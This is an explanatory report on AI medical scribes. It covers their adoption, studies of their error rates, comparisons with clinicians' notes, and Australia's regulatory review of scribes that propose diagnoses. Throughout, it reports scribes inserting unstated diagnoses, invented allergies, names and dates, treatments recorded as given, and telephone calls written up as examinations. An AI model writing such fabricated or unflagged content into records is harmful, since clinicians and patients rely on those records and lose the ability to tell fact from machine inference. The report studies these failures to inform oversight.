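# Clinician oversight of AI scribes and diagnostic suggestions, and why AI-generated content should be identifiable

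## What do AI scribes and diagnostic suggestions add to a medical record?

An AI scribe is software that records a medical consultation, or receives a record of one, and drafts the clinical note. Vendors and health services also call it a digital scribe, an ambient scribe or ambient voice technology. The note is the entry a clinician makes in the patient's record after a visit. It covers the patient's complaint, the examination findings, the clinician's assessment and the next steps, and whoever sees the patient afterwards works from it.

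An AI scribe composes text from the whole conversation, whereas dictation software, which is much older, types only what the doctor dictates. In the editorial *AI Scribes in Health Care*, Leung (2025) relates this difference to three stages that Coiera and colleagues proposed in 2018. In the first stage, the clinician writes with help from dictation and templates. In the second, software summarises the conversation and the clinician corrects the summary. In the third, software documents the visit alone, with human input only in exceptional cases. Leung describes health services as moving firmly into the second stage. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical products in Australia, already includes a third-stage product in its worked examples, an agent that files the note and orders follow-up tests without a clinician's review.

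Some scribes also make diagnostic suggestions, proposing diagnoses the clinician did not state. This is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice on diagnosis, tests or treatment. Scribes and decision support used to be separate products. According to The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (2026), the scribe company Heidi recently announced an add-on that can analyse the summary of a consultation and make recommendations. Some doctors were already using their scribes for clinical decisions without an add-on. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, asked general practitioners (GPs) how they used their scribes, and 20 of the 216 current users who answered described this kind of help, such as refining a diagnosis or listing other conditions that might explain the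 symptoms.

### Who uses them, and what they gain

Doximity, a professional network for doctors, surveyed US physicians between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 29% used ambient listening or AI scribes, up from 20% the previous spring. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered a broader category and found that 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Use of AI for "assistive diagnosis" rose from 12% to 17% over the same period.

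Estimates of how many British GPs use AI scribes differ widely. Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 GPs were using a scribe in September and October 2025, on average in 60% of their consultations. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using one in August 2025. A few weeks of growth can't explain that gap. Both teams relied on volunteers, one through a market research company whose panel skewed young and male, the other through an online doctors' network, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for all UK GPs.

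Australian estimates of scribe use also differ, probably because the surveys asked different questions. *GPs AI scribe use doubles in one year* (Wisbey, 2025) reported that 40% of respondents to a poll by the GPs' college were using scribes "in your general practice", which may have included colleagues' use and trials. When The Medical Republic and its partner Healthed asked 1,535 GPs in 2026 whether they personally used a scribe for consulting, 18.7% said yes.

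The best evidence on benefits comes from two randomised trials. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes, Nabla or DAX Copilot, or to usual practice for two months, starting in November 2024. The Nabla group spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while the DAX Copilot group showed no significant change. Burnout and task load scores improved with both scribes, although doctors used them in only about 30% of visits. The second trial, described in UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, randomised 66 clinicians. With the scribe, they reported less exhaustion and spent less time on notes, but Consultant360 reports that their professional fulfilment did not improve significantly. A systematic review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden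 in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the certainty of the time savings as low.

Many clinicians value AI scribes for more than the time they save. Mara Gordon, a family physician in New Jersey, writes in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026) that her scribe lets her make eye contact with patients instead of staring at a screen. She also worries that employers will fill the saved time with more patients. There is some sign of this. In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) followed the rollout of a scribe called Abridge across a US hospital network and estimated that access to it added five or six visits per physician per month, each with another draft to check.

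### From the conversation to the signed note

Gordon first asks the patient for consent, then starts an app on her phone and puts the phone on the desk. The Therapeutic Goods Administration tells Australian clinicians that they must obtain informed consent before using a scribe. In the UK, only 63% of the scribe users in Blease and colleagues' survey routinely asked for consent. One GP who did not ask saw no difference between a scribe and a Dictaphone.

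The app then sends the audio to a remote server, where speech recognition software separates the voices and produces a transcript. Aslim and colleagues report that, on Abridge's own benchmark, the software recovers 97% of medical terms but has a word error rate of 12.7%, or about one error for every eight words spoken. Small words can matter as much as medical ones. Gordon warns that scribes sometimes confuse "I do" with "I do not", which could reverse a patient's answer about having chest pain.

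Next, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns the transcript into a draft summary. It may also use other sources. Abridge, for example, draws on notes from earlier visits, diagnoses already in the record and the diagnosis entered for the current visit. So a sentence in the draft can be true of the patient without being based on anything said that day.

The summary goes into a template, which commonly has sections for the history of the present illness, the physical examination, and the assessment and plan. The template makes notes orderly but also uniform, and a GP in Blease and colleagues' survey complained that the scribe "makes every consult look the same". The summary can include only what the microphone picked up or what was already on file. If a doctor notices that a patient looks grey but doesn't say so, the software can't record it. Hassey and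 Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where’s Wally? & Nobody's Story*, an essay critical of scribes, add that clinicians may start voicing impressions they once kept to themselves, so that part of the consultation becomes a performance for the machine.

The result is the draft note, the scribe's text before a clinician has reviewed and signed it. In Abridge's review screen, the physician sees the draft beside the transcript. She can edit the draft but not the transcript, and she can highlight any passage of the draft to see the part of the conversation it is based on, a feature generally called a source link. When she has finished editing, she signs the note.

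Scribes and other software then turn the text into referral letters, discharge summaries and billing codes. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) reminds clinicians that AI-generated information may reach other organisations in the records they share. Eileen Kim, an informatics specialist whom Gordon interviewed, describes how an error spreads when an overloaded doctor signs a note without checking it properly and another AI tool later reads it. A scribe that draws on earlier notes can spread an error without a second tool, by carrying a mistake from a signed note into a new draft.

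### Four kinds of sentence in one note

In an invented consultation, a 56-year-old man with no heart disease in his record tells his GP, "I've had this tightness in my chest for two weeks." It comes on when he climbs the stairs to his flat and goes away if he stops on the landing. Lately he has been taking the lift. He mentions that his father had a heart attack at 52. The GP examines him, orders an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and blood tests, and asks him to come back in a week, but she does not name a cause.

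The scribe's draft reads:

> Tightness in chest for two weeks. Symptoms are exertional and resolve with rest. Exercise tolerance is reduced. Stable angina. Plan: ECG and bloods, review in one week.

Leaving aside the plan, each sentence has a different relation to what happened in the room.

| Sentence in the draft | What lies behind it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Tightness in chest for two weeks. | The patient's own words, barely trimmed | Reported as said |
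| Symptoms are exertional and resolve with rest. | His account of the stairs and the landing | Reworded |
| Exercise tolerance is reduced. | He has been taking the lift | Inferred from the talk |
| Stable angina. | Nobody said it | A diagnosis nobody mentioned |

The rewording is fair, though "exertional" is more likely to make a medical reader think of the heart than a remark about stairs is. The inference is less certain, because he may be unable to manage the stairs or may just be afraid to try. Gordon describes a real case of a wrong inference. Her patient had metastatic cancer and, after many conversations with his doctors, still did not believe it. In the scribe's draft, this became a statement that he had been misdiagnosed.

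Stable angina is chest discomfort caused by poor blood supply to the heart. It follows a predictable pattern, typically appearing with effort and easing with rest. It is a sensible guess for this patient, and the GP may well have had it in mind when she ordered the ECG. But she had not said it or decided on it, and the draft does not mark it as "possible" or "query". A hospital doctor who reads the note next month will think the man has been diagnosed with heart disease.

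The four sentences look alike on the page, with the same typeface and flat clinical style, and the one with the least evidence behind it is also the shortest and most confidently worded. A later reader could not tell where "Stable angina" came from. It might come from an old entry in the record or from a suggestion feature, which in some countries would make the scribe a medical device. It might also be a hallucination, a statement that nothing in the consultation or the record supports. Studies differ widely on how often scribes produce hallucinations.

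According to Aslim and colleagues, Abridge checks the note while generating it and grades doubtful claims by how well the transcript supports them, from directly supported, through reasonable and questionable inferences, to contradicted. It also grades how much harm a claim could do if left uncorrected. It then rewrites the claim, deletes it, or treats the flag as a false alarm. A questionable inference that remains in the draft reads like any other line unless the physician highlights it and checks the transcript.

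The draft also omits the father's heart attack at 52, which came up in the consultation and bears directly on the son's risk.

### What the signature carries

A clinician who signs off a note accepts it as their own entry in the record, so "Stable angina" becomes the GP's statement. A contributor to Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, calls the signature a "professional endorsement" of the note, and the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care also holds the clinician responsible for its accuracy. Often only the signed text is kept. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps audio and transcripts for 30 days, after which a reader who doubts a sentence can't check it against either.

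The accuracy of the note therefore depends on the minute or two the clinician spends reading the draft. Aslim and colleagues found that physicians kept the AI note in only 29% of recorded sessions. However, physicians who accepted the AI's content left an average of 83% of its text unchanged, and that share rose as they gained experience. Aslim and colleagues think physicians learned to structure their visits in ways that produced better drafts. The data would look the same if physicians had begun to read less closely, because they don't show whether anyone checked the unedited sentences.

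Reviewing a note is a different task from writing one. If the GP wrote the assessment line from memory, she would have to choose between "angina", "possible angina" and "chest tightness, cause unclear", and in choosing she would work out what she thought. Derksen and colleagues cite earlier research that note-taking supports clinical reasoning in this way. When she reviews a draft, the line is already filled in and she only has to decide whether to object. The omission is harder to catch because she has to remember the father without any reminder in the draft, perhaps at the end of a clinic of thirty patients.

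Having an AI scribe write the note may also weaken that memory. Hassey and Gooch argue from their experience as GPs that it does. Leung points to a study outside medicine in which people who wrote with a language model recalled less of the work afterwards. The study is weak evidence about doctors, because they took part in the conversation they are trying to remember.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice or to miss something the machine did not flag. The GP would be following wrong advice if she kept "Stable angina" because it sounded right. She would be missing something if she assumed a fluent draft was complete and never thought of the father.

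Provenance is stored information on where content came from, which system or person produced it, and who changed or approved it. For the angina line, it would record that the scribe wrote the words, that nothing in the transcript matched them, and that the GP signed the note without changing them. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care advises clinicians to label records that AI helped to create, but a label on the whole note would not distinguish the patient's own words from the unspoken diagnosis.

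## How often are AI-written notes wrong, and in what ways?

In published tests, the share of AI drafts with at least one error ranges from under a third to nearly all. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, got both figures from the same notes by changing only how strict they told the reviewer to be. Their study also gives one of the most detailed accounts so far of what commercial scribes get wrong.

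### A count across three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three AI scribes, labelled A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. No real patients took part. British clinicians talked to actors in 57 of the consultations, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the team wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C were given replayed audio, while Scribe A was given transcripts. Scribe A also produced two notes per consultation, in different templates, so it supplied half of the notes.

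AI models did almost all the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. Eleven times it looked for one known kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and once it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each of these with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject any error they could justify rejecting. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, about one in ten of those reviewed.

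Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one verified error, and the worst had 18. The 618 findings overlap because two searches could report the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that they amount to about 265 distinct errors, though another way of grouping them gives 352 to 529. Under a written rubric, 476 of the findings count as critical, meaning the error could plausibly change what a clinician does or endanger the patient. That proportion is high partly because earlier filters had removed most trivial candidates.

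Thirty of the team's own scripts deliberately included details that scribes tend to mishandle. Only 18% of the notes from those scripts had a verified error, compared with 43% of the notes from the British recordings, so the planted details did not inflate the result. Errors appeared in 21% of Scribe A's notes, 40% of B's and 42% of C's. However, Scribe A did not have to recognize speech, and Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products.

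The scribes had no patient record to work from. In many clinics, the record would supply the patient's name and sex, and the scribe would have the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. However, both figures leave out any errors the AI reviewers missed, which biases them downward. A companion paper from the same team found that AI judges are close to chance at detecting omissions from a note.

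The human checks were small. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of the 21 verified findings he or she reviewed, and an independent clinician upheld 12 out of 12. This agreement is less reassuring because the two also judged as genuine errors all 13 candidates that the AI panel had rejected, which were mixed in without labels. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether nearly all the flagged errors are real or whether clinicians asked to check a flag tend to agree with it.

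Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, and the authors build commercial tools for evaluating AI, so they have an interest in buyers worrying about error rates. They have published their prompts, model versions and the verdict on each finding, so others can rerun the method. But outsiders cannot recheck the figures for each scribe, because the authors have not published the notes or named the products.

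### What the scribes got wrong

The table gives the five largest groups of errors in the study, plus a small one that fits no published classification.

| Kind of error | Verified findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines wrong or missing | 111 | 47 | 33 | The patient answers the allergy question, but the note lists a prescription and no allergy status |
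| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A patient whose name is inaudible becomes "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Stated diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 | The clinician suggests gastroenteritis, but the note has only the advice that followed |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes August 9, 2026 |
| Telephone call written up as a physical examination | 42 | 13 | 10 | The note of a call has an examination section describing a rash |
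| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | A splint that the clinician decided against appears as applied |

The errors about medicines and allergies are the easiest to connect with harm. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording did not catch the patient's answer to the allergy question, but Scribe B's note listed an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might withhold it. Another note by Scribe B recorded half of a patient's actual paracetamol dose. In a third case, a patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but Scribe C's note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned.

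In both the aspirin allergy and the invented names, the audio left a gap and the scribe filled it with a specific fact. Access to the patient's record would prevent most invented names, but the record wouldn't contain an answer the patient gave for the first time that morning. It is unclear how often scribes fill gaps this way, because Fox and colleagues did not count the times a scribe left a gap blank or marked something as unknown.

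Scribes B and C both recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet Scribe C's note still had an examination section. This matters because doctors give different weight to what a patient reports and what a colleague has observed. If a patient says over the phone that a rash looks flat, an examination section presents that description as a clinical finding.

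In the notes with missing diagnoses, the clinician named a cause but the note left it out, which is the reverse of the "Stable angina" problem. All 53 findings came from Scribe A and occurred with both of its templates. This looks like a flaw in how the product lays out its notes, which its maker could probably fix.

Scribes also recorded plans as if someone had already carried them out. One note said the patient had an ECG in the clinic that day, when the patient still had to book it at reception. Another listed two antibiotic prescriptions where the doctor had offered a choice between two drugs. The two groups of errors of this kind included 46 findings, of which 44 were critical under the rubric. If the man with chest tightness had a note like the first one, the next doctor might look for a missing result instead of noticing that nobody had done the test.

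The clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made the same kind of error. The error is hard to classify because the scribe neither invented nor misheard the clinician's words, but failed to record that she had changed her mind. All 11 findings come from this one consultation, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

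Real clinic visits have complications that a two-person script leaves out. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, doctors described a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Another draft included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy orders because a nurse had come in to ask about them.

### Why published error rates disagree

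To see how much the counting standard mattered, Fox and colleagues compared four ways of reviewing the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of their notes. The original, strict instruction was to reject a candidate if there was a defensible reason to. The lenient one was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

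| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted as errors | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both models plus tiebreak, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

The notes and transcripts were the same throughout. Changing the instruction raised the share of notes judged faulty from 28% to 97%, and replacing one strict reviewer with another doubled it. The lenient reviewer accepted all 134 errors that the strict panel had accepted, plus 889 more.

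Neither extreme is the true rate. The two clinicians in the human checks called all 13 of the panel's rejected candidates errors, which suggests that doctors' own standards are closer to the lenient end, although these two accepted nearly every candidate as an error. The headline figure of one note in three is best read as a low estimate, because it counts only errors that looked important and that a hostile reviewer could not explain away.

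A stricter or looser standard also changes which errors appear most common. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes using scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's part and researchers the patient's, and the residents then searched the 44 resulting drafts for errors. They found 127, an average of 2.9 per draft, and 31 drafts (70%) had at least one. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. One draft, for example, did not specify which ear an examination finding referred to. Omissions made up 76% and 86% of errors in two other tests that Fox and colleagues cite, but their own figure is only 23%.

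Newer scribes may leave less out, but the strict panel's method alone would be enough to produce a low omission figure. The panel upheld 32% of candidate errors on matters of fact, such as a wrong dose, but only 6% of candidate omissions, which require a judgement about what belongs in the note. It also accepted a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note, which explained 10 of the rejections in a sample of 40 rejected omissions. A doctor who doesn't find an allergy under "Allergies" may well call it missing, even if the note mentions it elsewhere.

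Two studies that measured the share of notes with at least one omission found similar rates. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI drafts and found omissions in 18%. The other study found them in 15.4% of notes.

Reviewers also disagree about inferences. Some would count a line like "Exercise tolerance is reduced" as an error, while others would call it a fair summary. Fox and colleagues describe a study by one vendor's researchers in which treating clinically reasonable inferences as supported by the conversation by itself lowered the share of flagged notes from 35% to 9%.

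The same error rate can sound trivial or alarming depending on whether it is counted per sentence or per note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 450 AI-written notes sentence by sentence. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, but the notes had about 29 sentences each, so the 191 faulty sentences amount to roughly four for every ten notes. The doctors judged 44% of them major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The scribe also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, or almost four per note, although most of these omissions were minor.

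*Beyond human ears* notes that some studies report hallucination rates of 1% to 3%, but that researchers define hallucinations differently. Some count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions and broader inconsistencies.

Even a well-defined error rate applies only to one version of a product. Asgari and colleagues, whose work has links to a scribe vendor, tested 18 set-ups on sets of 25 consultations. Rewriting the instructions to the model cut major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Making the model extract a list of facts before writing the note raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25, even though it sounds like a safety measure. Vendors update their products frequently, and a clinician would have no easy way to know about a change like this.

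### Ontario's test and reports from users

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, ran its own test before approving scribes for purchase by health-care providers. It gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings and asked medical professionals to assess the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed their comments on the 20 products that won approval. All 20 had made errors:

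- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Nine made something up.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

Some of the fabrications were treatment steps, such as referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Another fabrication was a statement that there were "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed this.

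The agency approved these products because accuracy counted for little in its scoring. It made up 4% of the marks, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario. There was no minimum score for accuracy, so a bidder could have scored zero on it and still been approved.

The Ontario figures count the products that made errors, so they don't show how often each product errs. With only two recordings, one bad note was enough to put a scribe on the list, and a single drug name that was hard to catch could account for many of the twelve wrong drugs. The test may also have made the scribes look more accurate than they are, because the companies generated their notes offline and, as the Auditor General of Ontario points out, could have processed the recordings several times. The companies did sign a statement that they had not edited the notes. CP24's report on the audit (2026) quotes the responsible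 minister, Stephen Crawford, as saying that doctors make any final decisions on prescribing. This protects patients only if the doctor notices that the note names the wrong drug.

Evidence from real patients is harder to interpret. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments that physicians at a large US hospital system submitted through the Abridge app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, the scribe covered 50,123 visits, and the physicians commented on 467 of them. After the researchers removed comments unrelated to safety, the largest group, at 18.5%, concerned medicines. Physicians reported misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for changing a dose gradually. They also reported drafts that listed conditions the patient did not have or attributed statements to the wrong person.

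Physicians commented on 0.93% of visits, but this figure doesn't measure how many notes had errors. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never left a comment, while one left 151. All the complaints in the sleep medicine category seem to come from one specialist. Physicians can also correct an error without reporting it, and busy ones probably do. Dai and colleagues present their results as a sign that safety problems exist in real use and make no claim about how common they are.

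User ratings look much better than the error counts. Permanente Medicine describes a pilot covering 63,000 visits in which clinicians rated 14% of the drafts. They gave four or five stars to 78% of those and one or two stars to 7%. These ratings are compatible with those counts because a clinician can be pleased with a draft that needs two corrections, and can rate it without comparing it with the conversation. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) reports that burnout scores improved in the randomised trial of Nabla and DAX Copilot, although both scribes produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

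Similar complaints have come from England, where 27 scribe products are in use. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes recording the wrong drugs and diagnoses.

### Are notes written by people any better?

Clinicians also make mistakes in their notes. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human-written notes average at least one error and four omissions each. An error rate for AI drafts is hard to judge without a comparable figure for the notes that the drafts replace, and the study of 565 notes did not include one.

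*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 97 real outpatient visits to compare notes from an AI scribe called Suki with notes from physicians. Two reviewers assessed both notes for each visit without knowing who or what had written them. They found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

Physicians hallucinated in a fifth of their notes partly because of how the study was set up. They had not attended the visits and worked from the recording and transcript, so that they had the same information as the scribe. Unlike the treating doctor, they could not draw on having met the patient. The reviewers may also have used a broad definition, since they only had to mark hallucinations as present or absent. The same reviewers applied the same standard to both kinds of note, so the gap of 11 percentage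 points is more informative than either figure alone.

The study has other weaknesses. All its authors had ties to Suki's maker, one physician per specialty wrote all the comparison notes, and the sample excluded visits in other languages and recordings with very poor sound. But the result on hallucinations was unfavourable to the company's product. Reviewers nevertheless preferred the AI note more often than the physician's, by 47% to 39%. They found the AI notes more thorough and better organised, but wordier and slightly less accurate.

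AI scribes did far worse in a larger comparison. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, who were physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 30 raters who did not know the source of each note scored its quality in ten areas, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was especially large for a patient with acute low back pain, with average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for the humans and 20.3 for the scribes, according to Federal Practitioner.

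These scores measure overall quality, so a note can lose points for being long-winded or badly organised without containing a false statement. The rating scale, a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two people used the standard version to rate the same 220 emergency department notes, and their scores were almost unrelated. Using many raters reduces that problem, and random disagreement would not produce a 23-point gap in favour of the humans. But the human note-takers worked from recordings, with no patients waiting, and probably wrote better notes than they would have in a clinic.

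AI scribes do better when their notes are compared with notes from ordinary practice. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation in an outpatient department, the AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, but the evaluation compared only 18 pairs of notes. A review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, describes a study of 710 emergency visits that compared AI scribes with human scribes, who are employed to write notes for doctors. Quality was similar for adult patients, but the AI notes were worse for children.

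AI notes were more thorough than clinicians' notes in the Suki study and the outpatient trial, but much less thorough in the veterans' study. Clinicians' notes scored higher for accuracy in all three, though the difference was small in the first two (4.13 against 3.98, and 4.83 against 4.67, on a five-point scale). On current evidence, an unedited AI draft is somewhat more likely than a clinician's own note to contain something false. It is unclear whether the draft also leaves out more, and this probably depends on how much time the clinician would otherwise have had to write.

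### Accents, interpreters and noisy rooms

Errors can enter a note when a scribe transcribes speech incorrectly, and this could affect some patients more than others. Supply Ontario asked bidders to describe how they controlled for bias, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that it did not ask for any test results, so a scribe that often mistranscribed patients with certain accents could have passed the evaluation.

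The research on accents is mixed. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* tested one scribe with seven accents, using the same transcripts for each, and found no significant difference in the number of errors. But the audio came from a controlled set-up, and in real consultations people talk over each other and turn away from the microphone. *Accents Still Confuse AI* reports that the speech recognition software scribes depend on performs better with some accents than others. Several doctors interviewed about editing their drafts also blamed accents for errors.

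These findings may be less contradictory than they look. A language model can often use the rest of the sentence to correct a misheard everyday word, so the summary may be right even when the transcript is wrong. It would be less likely to correct the name of an uncommon drug.

Speech impairments had a clearer effect in the same test of one scribe. The scribe recognised words almost perfectly in recordings of speakers with a cleft palate, but much less accurately in recordings of speakers with a phonological impairment, which affects the pattern of sounds a person uses.

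Background noise seems to matter less than other voices. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated all six products it tested as excellent at ignoring noise that was not conversation. Two did poorly when several people were speaking, and another did poorly with interruptions. In the veterans' study, the scribes fell further behind the human note-takers in the one visit with background noise and the one with medical masks. With only one visit of each kind, the effect of the sound is hard to separate from the difficulty of the case.

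When a consultation uses an interpreter, the interpreter's mistakes can end up in the AI scribe's notes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) recorded five scripted consultations between an English-speaking clinician and Spanish-speaking patients or caregivers. The interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. Both were much more likely to repeat mistakes in translating the patient's words (8 and 10 out of 10) than the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10).

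The percentages are based on only 20 mistakes and on recordings from August 2025, so they could easily be different for another product or set of scripts. The individual cases are more informative. In one, a parent said in Spanish that a child wheezed, and the interpreter left it out. One scribe picked up the wheezing from the Spanish and included it in the note, which no clinician relying on the interpreter could have done. In another, a patient said that he did not hear well and had a ringing in one ear, and the interpreter passed on only the ringing. The same scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems". Nothing in that draft would contradict what a doctor who spoke no Spanish had heard.

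## When does a scribe stop recording and start suggesting diagnoses?

"Stable angina" could have got into the GP's draft note in several ways, and regulators treat them differently. Regulators in Australia and Britain count a scribe with a feature for proposing diagnoses as a medical device, a product with a medical purpose that must meet safety and performance rules. An ordinary scribe that produced the same words by mistake while summarising would usually fall outside those rules.

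### How a suggestion gets into a note

A scribe can start suggesting diagnoses without being designed to, for example when the clinician says nothing that belongs under one of the note's headings. The GP in the chest-tightness example ordered tests without naming a cause, so the scribe had nothing to record under "Assessment". A language model tends to write whatever plausibly fits a heading, and a diagnosis is very plausible after a description of tightness that comes on with effort and goes away with rest. The scribe's maker could prevent this by instructing the model to leave the heading blank unless the clinician states an assessment.

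A summary can also suggest a diagnosis without naming one. Suppose the man had mentioned that he spent the previous weekend moving furniture. A draft that included the stairs but not the furniture would point towards his heart, while one that included only the furniture would point towards a strained muscle. Enrico Coiera, a professor of health informatics at Macquarie University in Sydney, says in The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review* that a plain readout of a conversation is a record. But a scribe that writes a summary or letter, he says, has "included something, excluded something else – that's making decisions". A scribe that also reads the patient's old records has years of entries to choose from.

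A scribe can also suggest a diagnosis less visibly, through clinical codes. These are standard labels for conditions and procedures, which health services use for billing, statistics and searching records. If the GP says "chest tightness", a scribe can match her words to the code for that symptom. If it picks the code for angina because the patient talked about stairs, it has made a diagnosis. A practice that later searches its records for heart patients will find the patient, even if the written note doesn't mention angina.

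A scribe suggests diagnoses most openly when the clinician presses a button, often labelled "insights", that produces possible diagnoses, tests or treatments. If these suggestions appear in a separate panel, she can tell them from her own assessment. But some products can regenerate the whole summary with the suggestions included, which mixes them with sentences about what the patient said. Clinicians can also get suggestions by asking the scribe, as some of the British GPs in Derksen and colleagues' survey did.

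### Australia's review of scribes

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) reviewed Australia's rules for medical software in 2024 and published *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* in July 2025. Developers said their scribes were not medical devices because they only summarised clinical notes, but users told the agency that scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" that the clinician had not identified. The TGA concluded that scribes with this function appeared to be medical devices that needed approval before sale, and that companies might be supplying them illegally.

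The word "frequently" came from participants in a consultation on medical software in general. The TGA did not count how many scribes made suggestions or how many notes contained them. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* reported that the TGA did call for a separate review of scribes.

That review had three stages, according to Harradine's agency presentation, *Software and AI compliance and reforms*. Officials first identified suppliers and what their products could do, then explained the rules to the industry, and then asked companies to provide information voluntarily. The TGA's supplier form, *Digital Scribes*, warned that a company whose product was likely to be a device might have to withdraw it or remove the features that would make it one.

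In August 2026, Tracey Duffy, who heads the agency's product quality division, told a conference in Sydney that the review had "moved into compliance action". This targeted organisations that had deployed a scribe operating as a medical device without seeking approval. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that she also criticised products whose functions had expanded beyond their original scope and companies that did too little to monitor their AI in use. She said action could follow over the next 12 months under existing law.

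The TGA published the results in October. According to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026), the TGA had identified about 100 suppliers and received 40 responses to its survey. It then examined the 12 most widely used scribes, including products from Heidi, Lyrebird and Microsoft.

| The TGA's view of the product | Number of products |
|---|---|
| Has functions likely to make it a medical device | 8 |
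| Status unclear without more information | 2 |
| Unlikely to be a medical device | 2 |

These 12 products are not a random sample, so two-thirds is a poor estimate for all 100 or so suppliers. The popular scribes may have more features than the rest, but they are also the ones an Australian doctor is most likely to have. The count covers what the products can do, so a scribe with an unused insights button counts the same as one that adds a diagnosis to every note. The TGA observed that many of the products began as tools for transcription and paperwork, and that some suppliers may never have considered whether the device rules applied to them.

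Harradine lists the TGA's powers, which range from education and warning letters to injunctions, civil penalties and criminal prosecution. The agency intends to seek voluntary compliance first and escalate if necessary.

### Where the TGA draws the line

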